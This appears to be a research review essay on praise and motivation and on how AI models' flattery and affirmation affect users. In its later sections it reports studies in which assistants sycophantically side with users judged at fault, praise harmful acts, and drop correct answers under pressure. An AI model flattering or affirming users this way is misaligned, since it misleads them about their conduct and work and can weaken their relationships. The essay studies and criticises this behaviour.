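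Li and Bates (2019) posed the most direct challenge in *You Can't Change Your Basic Ability, but You Work at Things, and That's How We Get Hard Things Done*. They ran three studies with a total of 624 schoolchildren in China, using a procedure close to the original. Praise for intelligence did not harm the children's performance after failure, and the children's mindsets were unrelated to their ability or school grades.

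Mueller and Dweck found the same effects in several American ethnic groups, in a small town and in a large city, and argued that the phenomenon was important for all children. A result that general should also hold in China, even if Chinese schools treat effort differently. The drop in scores is also the finding of theirs with the least outside support. The later experiments with tangrams, imagined exams, hidden names and computer games measured feelings, preferences and ratings, not whether people solved fewer problems after failing.

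The original effects are also suspiciously large. Across the four experiments in which children failed, the difference in later performance between praise for effort and praise for intelligence ranged from about 0.7 to 1.35 standard deviations. Small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it, because a small sample can detect only a large effect. In the later studies by other groups, the gaps between process and person praise were mostly around 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations, and they were in how people said they felt. A sensible guess is that person praise makes failure somewhat more unpleasant but has little or no effect on performance.

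If the proposed explanation is right and a fixed view of ability does the damage, then teaching students a growth mindset should help them a good deal. Sisk, Burgoyne and colleagues (2018) combined studies of such lessons and found an average improvement in achievement of 0.08 standard deviations. Macnamara and Burgoyne (2023) found an average improvement of 0.05, which was no longer statistically significant once they corrected for journals' tendency to favour positive results. Burnette and colleagues (2023) argue that students who need the most help benefit more than average.

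These reviews make it unlikely that rewording a compliment will transform anyone's education by changing their mindset. But they cover lessons about the mind and mostly measure school achievement over weeks or months, so they don't refute a finding about how a child feels ten minutes after failing a puzzle.

Adolescents can hear praise for effort as a consolation prize or a sign of low ability, according to a 2018 review by Amemiya and Wang that Henderlong Corpus and Good cite. This fits research showing that older children come to see effort and ability as a trade-off. In a 2008 study by Lam, Yim and Ng, effort praise increased students' interest only if they thought that effort and ability go together. Henderlong Corpus and Good therefore favour praise for strategy. For example, a writer with a middling story may not want to hear that they obviously worked very hard on it, but few would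 mind hearing that it was a good decision to keep the mother's name out of the quarrel.

### What this means for assistants

Current models mostly praise products, especially for their insight. The most famous warning in the research on praise is about a kind of praise they give less often, so a company could follow it fully while changing few of its assistant's compliments.

The experiments provide less evidence about product praise, but that evidence is fairly encouraging. In the tangram experiment, product praise worked as well as process praise, and in the doll experiment it worked nearly as well on most measures. Only Mueller and Dweck's fifth-graders did clearly worse after praise for their score than after praise for their effort. These results don't show that product praise is harmless when an assistant gives it several times a day, or when the product isn't good.

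Praise for insight is harder to classify. "That's an insightful reading" describes the reading, but a user may hear it as a remark about their intelligence, because insight is also a quality of mind. Some evidence suggests that the grammar matters. Skipper and Douglas describe a 2007 experiment by Cimpian and colleagues in which children heard either "You are a good drawer" or "You did a good job drawing". After a later mistake, the children told they were good drawers were unhappier and more likely to give up. By that standard, "an insightful reading" is safer than "you're an insightful reader".

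But the children in that experiment heard the praise over a few minutes. An assistant might tell someone who talks to it every day that their thoughts are insightful, and do so hundreds of times a year. After enough of these compliments, they could reasonably conclude that the assistant considers them an insightful person, even if it has never said so.

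## Does approval from a machine count?

Most of the praise in the experiments on motivation came from people, or from a source the participants believed was a person. Praise from a machine has some of the same effects. People enjoy it even when they know it is baseless, and it may help them learn simple skills. But people find supportive words less caring when they think a machine wrote them, and it is still unclear whether people work harder for a human reader than for a machine.

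### Praise as a social reward

Other people's good opinion is a social reward. It is pleasant, and people tend to repeat whatever earned it. *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum* (2008) reports brain scans of 19 people as they received money and signs of a good reputation. Both rewards activated overlapping parts of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to many kinds of reward. The researchers see this as support for the idea that the brain values very different things in a "common neural currency".

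Praise and money both produce a response in the striatum, but they tend to have opposite effects on people's interest in an activity. We therefore can't use the shared response to predict how someone will behave later, and experiments that measure behaviour are a better guide.

In *Social Rewards Enhance Offline Improvements in Motor Skill*, Sugawara, Tanaka and colleagues (2012) trained 48 people to tap a sequence such as 4-1-3-2-4 on a keyboard with the left hand, as quickly and accurately as they could. The participants thought evaluators in another room were watching through a webcam. After training, one group watched clips in which the evaluators praised their performance. Another group watched the same clips but believed the praise was for someone else, and a third group watched nothing. The next day, everyone expected a different task but was tested on the same sequence.

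All three groups had improved overnight, as people usually do on this task. Those who had heard praise for their own tapping improved by 20%, compared with 14% for those who had watched praise for someone else and 13% for those who had heard none. The group praised for their own tapping did no better than the others on a new sequence, random tapping or a memory test, so they were probably not just trying harder on the second day. The researchers suggest that praise releases dopamine in the striatum, which helps the brain store what it has just practised. They didn't scan anyone's brain, so this is only a hypothesis. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because each group had only about 16 people.

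Nobody had actually watched the participants. The evaluators were actors who had recorded their praise in advance, so it contained no information about anyone's tapping. The researchers excluded five participants from the main analysis for suspecting this. Those five improved by 17% on average, but they are too few to show whether praise helps someone who doubts it is real.

Praise can also impair skilled performance. Lipnevich and Smith (2008), in *Response to Assessment Feedback*, describe a 1990 study by Roy Baumeister and colleagues in which praise improved performance on a task that needed only effort but worsened it on a task that needed skill, perhaps because it made people self-conscious. In the tapping experiment, the praise came after practice, when it could no longer distract anyone.

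Shiomi, Okumura and colleagues (2020), in *Two is better than one*, gave a similar tapping task to 96 young adults in Japan, but robots did the praising. Some participants sat in front of one or two small talking robots, 28 centimetres tall, and others in front of a screen with animated versions of them. After each trial on the first day, the robot either made a neutral remark, such as how many trials were left, or gave two sentences of praise. When there were two robots, each gave one of the sentences, so the amount of praise was the same. The overnight improvements, worked out from the group averages, were:

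| | Robots in the room | Robots on a screen |
|---|---|---|
| No praise | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Praise from one robot | 7.8% | 5.8% |
| Praise from two robots | 14.6% | 11.6% |

Participants improved more when one robot praised them than when none did, and still more when two did. Whether the robots were physically present or on a screen made no reliable difference. This matters for assistants because most have no body, although even the on-screen robots had a face, a voice and moving arms.

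Participants improved more with two robots than with one, but they felt no happier and no more praised, so the pleasure of praise can't easily explain the difference. Hearing two sources agree may have made the praise more convincing, but the experiment didn't test this. It also had no comparison tasks like those in the earlier study, so the people who heard praise may simply have tried harder on the second day.

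Shiomi and colleagues conclude that praise from artificial beings improves skills much as praise from humans does. But nobody in their experiment heard praise from a human, and their results are hard to compare with those of the earlier study. People who heard no praise improved by 13% in that study and by about 3% in this one, so the two experiments must have differed in other important ways. Tapping a sequence is also very different from writing, and neither study is evidence that praise will help the writer of the kettle story remember a lesson about endings.

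### Compliments from computers

People seem to respond to compliments from computers even when they know the compliments mean nothing. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people work on a task with a computer. Some received praise they believed was sincere, some received praise they knew was unrelated to their work, and the rest received neutral feedback. Compared with the neutral group, people who knew the praise was baseless felt better, thought they had performed better, and liked the interaction and the computer more. They responded much like the people who believed the praise.

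These participants enjoyed empty compliments and also thought more highly of their performance because of them, which suggests that a notice saying "this assistant may flatter you" would not fully protect users. But each group had only about 14 people, enough to detect only a very large difference between sincere praise and flattery, so beliefs about sincerity may matter more than the experiment could show.

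The experiment supports the "computers are social actors" theory, which holds that people apply social habits to machines without thinking, and may be polite to a computer while denying that it has feelings. Bracken and Lombard (2004), in *Social Presence and Children*, found signs of the same thing in 42 children aged eight to ten. Those who heard praise from a computer later remembered more of the material than those who heard neutral feedback. Like the adult study, this one was small. It also had no group that heard praise from a teacher, so it can't show that a computer's praise works as well as a person's.

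People read less into praise from a computer, however. In *Affective Feedback from Computers and its Effect on Perceived Ability and Affect*, Mishra (2006) repeated a 1986 experiment by Meyer and colleagues, in which adults had taken warm praise as a sign of low ability, but used computers as the evaluators. Participants responded to the praise and blame, but they mostly took it at face value and speculated less about the reasons behind it.

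This may make a machine's praise safer in one respect. The engineer who feels insulted by a colleague's "Brilliant!" might find the same word from a computer pleasant but meaningless. But the result is twenty years old, and computers then couldn't plausibly form an opinion of anyone. People may well wonder what an assistant thinks of them if it remembers many of their past mistakes.

Beliefs about motive may also affect how people respond. *Machine talk* (Chai, Li and Huang, 2026) reports five studies of compliments from human staff and service robots in shops. Customers were more receptive to flattery from a robot than from a human, but they preferred praise from a human. They tended to see human flattery as selfish and human praise as kind, while they saw no particular motive in anything the robot said. A customer may suspect that a salesperson who gushes over a jacket wants the commission,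 but may appreciate the kindness of one who gives an honest opinion. A robot's compliments are less likely to prompt either reaction.

Customers apparently didn't hold the shop's motives against its robot, although the shop wants to sell the jacket whether a robot or a person serves them. Users may likewise be less suspicious of an assistant than of the company that trained it. Flattery could therefore work better from an assistant than from a person, particularly on users who would be wary of a human flatterer.

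Drawing attention to the robot's thought processes changed what customers thought of its motives and strengthened their preference for praise over flattery. Making it look more human had no effect on what they thought of its motives. Many assistants now show users a summary of their reasoning before they answer. If the finding applies to them, these summaries could make users more wary of flattery and more appreciative of honest praise, though reading about a robot in a shop is not much like using an assistant every day.

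### The same comments from a teacher or a computer

The studies of robots and computers show that people respond to praise from machines, but most don't compare it with the same praise from a person. To make that comparison, researchers have to keep the words the same and vary whether people believe they came from a person or a machine.

Lipnevich and Smith came close to testing this in an experiment with 464 American college students, who wrote an essay for a psychology course and revised it a week later. A third of the students got no detailed comments. Another third got comments they thought the instructor had written, shown with the student's first name and a picture of a professor. The rest got equivalent comments they thought a computer had produced. Half of each group also read a sentence of praise, such as "You made a very good start with this essay!"

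Detailed comments greatly improved the essays, and students did about equally well whether they thought the comments came from the instructor or the computer. Praise made no overall difference to the scores, whichever source it seemed to come from. Students who read praise later reported slightly less motivation than those who didn't (an effect size of 0.27), and this didn't depend reliably on the source either. There was therefore no sign that the instructor's praise did more good than the computer's in the one experiment here that varied both praise and its apparent source. However, the praise was only one standard sentence, which may have meant little beside a page of comments.

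The students thought the instructor's comments were more accurate and more helpful, even though the computer's were equivalent. Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?*, combined 41 studies and found no significant overall difference in learning between students who received feedback from AI and those who received it from people. Students' opinions of AI feedback were slightly lower on average, by 0.20 standard deviations, but the confidence interval (−0.67 to 0.27) is compatible with anything from a fairly strong preference for human feedback to a slight preference for AI.

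The studies' results also varied widely, and in most ordinary comparisons the AI and the human write different comments. An AI might give better advice that students take less seriously, and the two effects could cancel out. The average is therefore useful to a school choosing between AI and human feedback, but it doesn't show whether the source itself matters.

People sometimes prefer feedback from a machine. Lipnevich and Smith describe a 1988 study in which people processing magazine subscriptions trusted feedback from a computer more than identical feedback from their supervisor, and performed better with it. Workers may have good reason to wonder what a supervisor wants from them. The writer of the kettle story might have the same doubt about a publisher's compliments, but probably not about a friend's.

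### Believing that a person is there

*Same Feedback, Different Source* (Morris and Maes, 2026) is the most careful recent test of source attribution. Its analysis covers 148 people recruited online for a creative coding tutorial, in which beginners write short programs that draw pictures. The tutorial had four modules, on shapes, colours, interaction and a small project of the participant's own. After each module, participants submitted their code and received comments on its technical and creative sides.

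Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the comments from the same instructions, but 50 participants believed a human teaching assistant had written theirs. They waited 60 seconds for the comments. The other participants knew the comments came from AI, and 49 of them waited 5 seconds while another 49 waited 60. People normally wait longer for human feedback than for AI feedback, so without the delayed AI group, any difference between the human and AI groups might have been due to the wait.

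In their main analysis, Morris and Maes left out the people who didn't believe the human assistant was real. The 27 who believed it was, or were unsure, spent an average of 948 seconds on each module, 28% longer than the delayed AI group's 741 seconds (an effect size of 0.61). The researchers had planned to test five measures of behaviour, which made it more likely that at least one would differ by chance, so they required a p-value below 0.01. The difference in time missed that threshold, with a p-value of 0.013. This group's programs were not reliably longer or more complex.

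The other 23 people, 46% of the group, didn't believe a human had written the comments. One called them "pretty clearly from an AI". These people did worse than those who knew from the start they were dealing with AI. Compared with the delayed AI group, they spent less time on the task (an effect size of 0.70) and wrote shorter (0.82) and less complex (0.77) programs. About 26% said they had skimmed the feedback, compared with 7 to 10% in the other groups.

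Morris and Maes randomly assigned the label but not whether people believed it, so the difference between believers and disbelievers may not mean that a human reader motivates people and a fake one puts them off. Random assignment does allow a fair comparison of the whole groups, and that comparison suggests that the label had little or no effect on time overall. Judging by the effect sizes, the disbelievers spent somewhere around 500 to 560 seconds on each module. If so, the whole group with the human label averaged roughly 750 seconds, almost the same as the 741 seconds in the delayed AI group.

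The label may have helped believers and harmed disbelievers by similar amounts. Or it may have had no effect, if diligent, trusting people were more likely both to believe it and to work for longer. Believers and disbelievers had similar coding experience, use of AI, attitudes, age and sex, but they could still have differed in diligence. Believers agreed much more strongly that they would have put in the same effort without a reviewer (4.11 out of 5, against 3.04). Morris and Maes see this as a sign that a believable human reader strengthens people's own interest, but diligent people would answer that way anyway.

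The researchers asked about belief only after the tutorial, so it's also possible that enjoying the coding made people more willing to believe that a person had been reading it.

Oddly, the best-supported effect in the experiment came from waiting. People who waited 60 seconds for AI comments wrote more complex programs than those who waited 5 seconds (effect size 0.55), and this difference passed the stricter test. The longer wait may have given them time to think, though two people thought the system had a bug.

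One comment began "You've created a charming house scene", while others pointed out errors in the code. Because the comments mixed encouragement with correction, even if people work longer when they believe a human is reading, the experiment can't show that the human's praise is the reason. Having a person look at the work may matter more than the praise.

What people say about feedback can also be a poor guide to what they do with it. Believers spent longer on the tutorial, but their ratings of how helpful the comments were weren't reliably higher than the AI groups' ratings. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, found a similar gap in a mock job interview. Labelling the interviewer as a human or a computer changed how people responded to it, but not their impressions of it or the emotions they reported. A company that asked users whether they minded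 praise from a machine could therefore miss a difference in its effects.

For teachers, the more immediate concern is pupils who don't believe a person wrote their feedback. Many teachers now use AI to draft comments that they send under their own names, and pupils may notice. Morris and Maes suggest that labelling feedback as AI is safer when people wouldn't believe a human wrote it. The evidence that disbelief itself does harm is weak, but honesty is still a good reason to label the feedback.

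### Care and judgement

The evidence is stronger that people want a message about their feelings to come from a person. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which more than 6,000 participants received AI-written replies that expressed empathy. Participants found the same replies more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. They also found replies less empathic and less supportive when they suspected that AI had helped the human write them.

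*AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of the research, finds that people rate AI-written text as more empathic than human-written text, but rate a text lower when they think it came from AI. This effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. That makes sense, because a speaker that can't feel sad might truthfully claim to understand someone's situation, but not to share their sadness. When people wanted emotional engagement, they consistently chose a human over AI.

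These studies are about empathy, so applying them to praise takes some care. A user who doubts that an assistant has feelings will probably discount "I was so moved by your story", which expresses a feeling. They might doubt a judgement such as "The kettle scene works" for a different reason, if they aren't sure the assistant can tell good scenes from bad ones.

A machine's apparent lack of feeling can also be an advantage. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies, with 3,341 American adults, of support after minor unpleasant experiences such as a rude remark. Some participants took part in simulations, and others discussed a real experience with a person or an AI. People who received support from AI worried less that their supporter would think badly of them, which made them feel better. They also thought AI exceeded their expectations of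 its empathy by more than humans did.

This is consistent with the finding that people rate the same words as less empathic when they come from AI. Someone who expects no sympathy from a machine can be pleasantly surprised by a little of it and still think a friend would be more sympathetic. People reported how they felt immediately afterwards, so the results don't show whether the comfort lasts. The surprise may also wear off as people get used to assistants.

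Lipnevich and Smith found something similar with grades. Among students who had read comments from the instructor, those who had not seen their original grade scored 82.7 on their revised essays, and those who had seen it scored 79.6. When the comments came from the computer, the grade hardly mattered, with scores of 80.9 without it and 80.4 with it. Among the weakest students, those who saw a grade from the instructor scored about five points lower than those who didn't, while those who saw one from the computer scored about three points higher. Each of these groups had only about 20 students. Still, students may well find a low grade easier to accept from a computer because it won't be disappointed in them.

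Brain recordings give a little more support to the idea that human judgement carries more emotional weight. In *It's all in your head*, people read adjectives while expecting either a human or a computer to judge their personality. Their brains responded differently to negative words depending on which judge they expected. The recordings can't show whether this would affect their behaviour.

The evidence doesn't fully support the idea that a machine's praise pleases people less because the machine doesn't care, even if its criticism hurts less for that reason. In the essay experiment, the source changed the effect of a grade but not reliably that of praise, and people in the flattery experiment enjoyed praise they knew was empty. If machine praise did please people less, an assistant would be better suited to pointing out the faults in a draft than to approving of it.

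### What seems to need a person

A compliment from a machine seems able to be pleasant or informative, but it probably has to come from a human to make people feel that someone cares about them. Assistants therefore have a reason to avoid sentences such as "I'm so proud of you", whose value depends on the speaker's feelings. Users would lose little without them, since the children in the doll experiment reacted to such sentences much as they did to person praise.

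Praise from people can also change someone's position among them. The brain scans of social reward were about a good reputation, which exists in other people's minds. An editor who likes the kettle story may publish it, remember the writer's name and mention it to a colleague. If the writer's sister likes it, they have something new to talk about. An assistant's approval has none of these consequences, no matter how it is worded or how much the writer enjoys it. This is a reason to want some approval from people, but it doesn't mean that an assistant should withhold its own, or that sending users elsewhere would work. Experiments that last an hour or two also don't show whether months of approval from an assistant affect how much people value each other's.

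Researchers have not yet established whether people put more effort into work that a person will read. They could test this by making the human reader believable, for instance by having participants first meet the teaching assistant on a video call. Some participants would then receive comments that the teaching assistant had really written. Others would receive the same comments but be told, truthfully, that the teaching assistant wrote them for someone else's similar program and an AI selected them. Half of each group would also receive praise. If people work longer for the teaching assistant even without praise, having a human reader motivates them. If they do so only with praise, the approval has to come from a person to have this effect.

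## What affirming assistants do to their users

An assistant that takes its users' side can change how they see a quarrel, a friend or a political question, and people tend to prefer it to a more balanced one. The experiments behind these findings varied affirmation, which includes more than praise. "You were right not to invite him," for example, affirms a choice without praising anyone. Affirmation and praise often occur together, because a reply that defends what someone did easily turns into a compliment on their character. None of these experiments varied praise while keeping agreement the same, so how much we can learn about praise from each one depends on what its assistant wrote.

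### Advice about a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models side with their users. They used three sets of messages. The first had 3,027 requests for personal advice, which Reddit users or professional columnists had also answered. The second had 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. The third had 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

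The headline result, that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, is a difference in percentage points, and the relative increase is much larger. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* presented it as a relative increase, describing a chatbot as "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm someone's view. On the advice requests, humans affirmed the user in 39% of the replies that took a clear side. The counts in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint give an average of about 87% for the models, which is 48 points higher and more than twice the human rate. On the Reddit posts, the rate was 0% for humans and 51% for the models, a gap of 51 points, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. According to Stanford University (2026), the 49% figure covers both sets, so it is probably an average of the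 two gaps.

Neither figure shows how often a user hears approval, because the researchers counted only replies that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected what the user had done. On the advice requests, 57 to 86% of each model's replies did neither. When every reply is counted, the models explicitly affirmed the user about 25% of the time and humans about 12%. Two of the 11 models did so no more often than humans. "About twice as often" is a better summary than 49% because it holds with both ways of counting. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, on models that companies have since replaced.

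Only some of this affirmation included praise. The models gave none in the main test on the Reddit posts because they could reply only with a verdict. When the researchers allowed explanations, GPT-4o told someone who had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree in a park, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable."

Three experiments with 2,405 American adults then tested how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict, such as someone who shares the news of their wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas three weeks after their sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants then read a reply that told them they were either in the right or in the wrong. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which was instructed to treat their behaviour as either reasonable and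 morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

Both versions had instructions to be polite and empathic but none to praise the user. A little praise still appeared. The affirming reply about the pregnancy calls the user "thoughtful", while the critical one cites "a lack of consideration".

The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after affirmation than after criticism, on scales from 1 to 7. Repair means apologising, trying to improve things or changing one's own behaviour.

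| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, in a live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already know a great deal about their own quarrels. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation. Even so, people rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted their source more, and rated themselves about 13% more likely to return for similar advice.

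Neither a warmer tone nor a label saying that a human wrote the reply reliably changed how strongly people felt they were in the right, although people trusted the writer more when told it was human. People may therefore value approval more when they think it comes from a human, without being more swayed by it.

The comparison is weak because every participant was told that they had behaved either well or badly. The gap could therefore come from affirmation making people more self-righteous, criticism making them less so, or both. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. That is a fair reason, but without a neutral version, it is still unclear whether an affirming assistant makes people any surer of themselves than they would have been without advice.

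A later paper, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, suggests that criticism caused a good part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, who include Cheng, compared affirming replies with neutral ones in a supplementary study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, participants who received affirming replies did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who received neutral ones. These aren't the measures Cheng and colleagues used, but a large effect of affirmation on self-righteousness would probably have shown up in them.

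Affirming assistants may also influence users by leaving out the other person's point of view. In the live conversations, fewer than 10% of the affirming assistant's messages mentioned it. If this omission is the cause, the approval itself may be fairly harmless, and an assistant could tell someone that their anger made sense as long as it also mentioned why their sister might be angry.

### Three weeks of affirmation

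Ibrahim and colleagues ran five main studies with 3,075 American adults. Their affirming assistant, a version of GPT-4o, agreed with users' views and supported them. Their neutral assistant offered several perspectives without taking a side, and a second pass by the model deleted any validating language from its replies. Neither assistant was defined in terms of praise, but the second pass probably also deleted most compliments, so users of the affirming assistant probably received more praise as well as more agreement.

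The measure closest to praise is esteem support, which means validation and recognition of one's strengths. In the first study, 228 people rated it as much more important to get from someone close to them than from an AI (an effect size of 0.64). In the second, 391 people discussed a personal problem with one of the assistants. They rated the affirming assistant well above the neutral one for esteem support (0.73) and emotional support (0.54), but no higher for information (0.07). The affirming assistant was therefore providing support that people say they would rather get from someone close to them.

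In the third study, people who had just talked to the affirming assistant expected it to take slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (0.18). They were also more likely to feel they had talked about it enough (0.26).

The fourth study followed 1,364 people, most of whom had 12 conversations with an assistant over three weeks. The conversations were about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where support could do some harm. At the end, users of the affirming assistant still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but by a smaller margin than users of the neutral one (a difference of 0.37 points out of 7). They spent no less time with other people, but they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 (an effect size of 0.20).

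Ibrahim and colleagues think that friends seem less understanding when compared with an affirming assistant. People felt better understood by other humans than by the AI by 0.56 points when the assistant was neutral, but by only 0.13 points when it was affirming. In a statistical analysis, this smaller gap accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but the analysis can't establish it, because someone who has had a bad week with their friends will report feeling both less understood by them and less satisfied, regardless of how an assistant behaves.

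The drop in satisfaction is about a fifth of a point, on a measure the researchers planned as exploratory. It comes from comparing two assistants, so affirmation may have made people's social lives a little less satisfying, or hearing several perspectives may have made them a little more so. The researchers argue that small effects add up when hundreds of millions of people use assistants, which is true if the effects last. Three weeks is too short to tell whether people's dissatisfaction grows, levels off or disappears as they get used to an agreeable assistant.

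In the fifth study, 500 people had three exchanges with each of three unlabelled assistants: one affirming, one neutral and one that challenged users' views. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming assistant. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. If companies train on choices like these, their assistants will become more affirming whether or not they help users solve their problems. But nearly half of the participants chose one of the other assistants, so a company that offers only an affirming one ignores what many of its users prefer.

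### Whether users think more of themselves

The evidence conflicts on whether praise makes people conceited. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people more inclined to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues found no reliable effect (0.06) on how people compared themselves with the average person.

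That second result is informative because the study was large. Judging by the p-value of 0.263, the true effect is probably between about −0.05 and 0.17, so any effect is small. When people compared themselves with particular people in their lives, the effect was 0.11, which could also be due to chance.

The topics may account for the difference. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments by Rathje and colleagues, each with more than 1,000 Americans, who discussed political issues such as gun control and abortion. A chatbot that supplies good arguments for someone's politics gives them much more reason to think that they are clever and well informed than one that supports their decision to skip sleep.

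Timing may matter too. Rathje and colleagues studied brief conversations, while Ibrahim and colleagues compared people's self-ratings before and after three weeks. A compliment can raise someone's opinion of themselves for an afternoon but have no effect by the end of the month. The choice of comparison chatbot could also contribute, since one that disputes people's politics might lower their self-ratings, while a neutral one probably wouldn't.

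Rathje and colleagues' third experiment comes closest to testing praise alone. Some of the sycophantic chatbots offered facts on the user's side, while others only validated the user. People's attitudes became more extreme and more certain mainly because of the one-sided facts, and they enjoyed the conversation mainly because of the validation. This fits Batista and Griffiths's account of overconfidence, in which selected evidence misleads people even without warmth. The result suggests that what makes sycophancy pleasant can be separate from what makes it misleading, though it applies to compliments only by analogy, because validating a political opinion is still a form of agreement.

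Users may not notice that an affirming assistant is biased. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues found that about the same share of people spontaneously described the affirming assistant (7%) and the critical one (8%) as objective or fair.

There is also evidence that flattering advice can make people less extreme. Human Progress quotes the abstract of an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions in 30 settings from economics and the social sciences. The AI's advice was flattering and leaned towards what each person already favoured, yet on average it moved people away from that initial preference. Most of the experts the researchers surveyed had predicted the opposite. Presumably even slanted advice included points people hadn't considered. A less flattering assistant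 might have moved them further, but the result is a good reason not to assume that every agreeable assistant entrenches its users' opinions.

### Approval ratings and better writing

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) is closer to the case of a writer who wants an opinion on a draft than the studies of quarrels and political arguments are. It compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to correct mistakes, hold its position under pressure and "skip unnecessary praise". Two others were told to validate the user, one gently and the other even at the expense of accuracy. The fourth had no special instructions.

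This is the only one of these experiments with instructions about praise, but those instructions cover much else too. The objective version was also more critical and more concise, so those qualities could explain any difference in how people reacted.

In the first of two experiments, 200 people discussed policy questions with an assistant, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, and then rated it from 1 to 5. The objective version averaged 3.66 for respecting their views, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. It also scored lower than the version without special instructions on satisfaction (3.76 compared with 4.41) and trust (3.73 compared with 4.26). But when a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer in a separate test, the objective version ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version without special instructions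 and 9% for the most sycophantic version.

The two sycophantic versions did not get reliably better ratings than the ordinary model, which was already agreeable. Removing the most extravagant flattery may therefore lose a company fewer users than making its assistant blunt.

In the second experiment, 198 people each wrote two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They got feedback at least twice and revised their drafts. A language model that didn't know who had received which feedback then marked the emails out of 5. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on average, and the final marks barely differed between versions. Emails written with the objective version scored 0.03 points higher than those written with the ordinary one, with a confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.18. People using the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts,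 compared with 7 to 9 in the other groups, but their emails didn't score detectably higher.

Franker feedback with less praise neither helped nor harmed these emails by much. That is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to cut praise, but it gives little support to the idea that doing so improves writing. Most people also care little about a complaint about headphones. Frank feedback is more likely to discourage someone who has written a story about their late mother, and the experiment didn't test whether people wanted to write anything else afterwards.

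### Approval as a lesson in values

Praise can also influence what people think is good. If an assistant says "That's wonderful!" when someone plans to volunteer, but only lists practical considerations when someone plans to take up boxing, it conveys a view about how to live without stating it. A user may not notice this, because each reply sounds like ordinary friendliness.

*What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (Peterson, 2024) was an early attempt to map which intentions AI models approve of. Peterson gave six models statements of intention and had one of the six, GPT-3.5 Turbo, code each reply as approving (+1), neutral (0) or critical (−1). The approving category included encouragement as well as explicit praise. In Peterson's example, GPT-4o answered "That's great!" to someone who was thinking of campaigning for Joe Biden, but called the same plan for Donald Trump "a significant decision".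 Because a model's reply can change from one attempt to the next, the study relied on thousands of replies.

One experiment used about 100 everyday acts, from helping old people to lying to a partner, whose morality 234 people had already rated. The models' approval followed the human ratings closely, with correlations from 0.65 to 0.81. Another experiment used plans to support or oppose news outlets. Most of the models approved or criticised more than 70% of the time, while Claude 3 Sonnet did so only 35% of the time. The outlets' political leaning made little difference for most of the models once Peterson took reliability into account, though before that adjustment the models seemed to disfavour right-wing outlets. A third experiment, on political leaders, found no sign that models favoured leaders from their developers' countries.

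It is hard for an assistant to stay neutral. When a user wrote that they were overwhelmed and were "just gonna be a feminist", Claude replied that it had no strong opinion on feminism, then suggested counselling, self-care and not making rash decisions. Although the reply contained no criticism of feminism, its advice implied that the user should rest and then reconsider being a feminist.

The close match with human ratings can be consistent with Cheng and colleagues' finding that models often approve of people whom other humans condemn, because a correlation compares rankings, not levels. A model could rank every act exactly as people do and still approve of far too many of them. The statements also differ, since Peterson's users mostly announce an act in a sentence, whereas people who post about a conflict on Reddit explain why they acted as they did. That explanation gives a model that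 tends to accept its user's account much more to accept.

More recent tests suggest that whether a model approves of someone's conduct depends partly on who is asking. Naveed and Fain used 1,591 pairs of stories that described the same conflict from opposite sides. The ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini gave both parties a verdict of not at fault in 25% of the pairs. The rate was 63% for the most sycophantic version and still 19% for the objective one. Sometimes nobody is at fault, so not all of these verdicts are mistakes, but that can't explain why the rate rises with sycophancy.

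An assistant that approves of whoever is speaking gives users their own opinions back with added authority. An assistant with consistent standards poses a different danger, because it could spread those standards to a great many people. Reducing one danger can increase the other. If a company makes its assistant's praise more selective, users can learn more from it about the quality of their work, but also about the assistant's tastes. An assistant that reliably admired understatement, for example, could teach a great many writers to end their stories on a small domestic detail.

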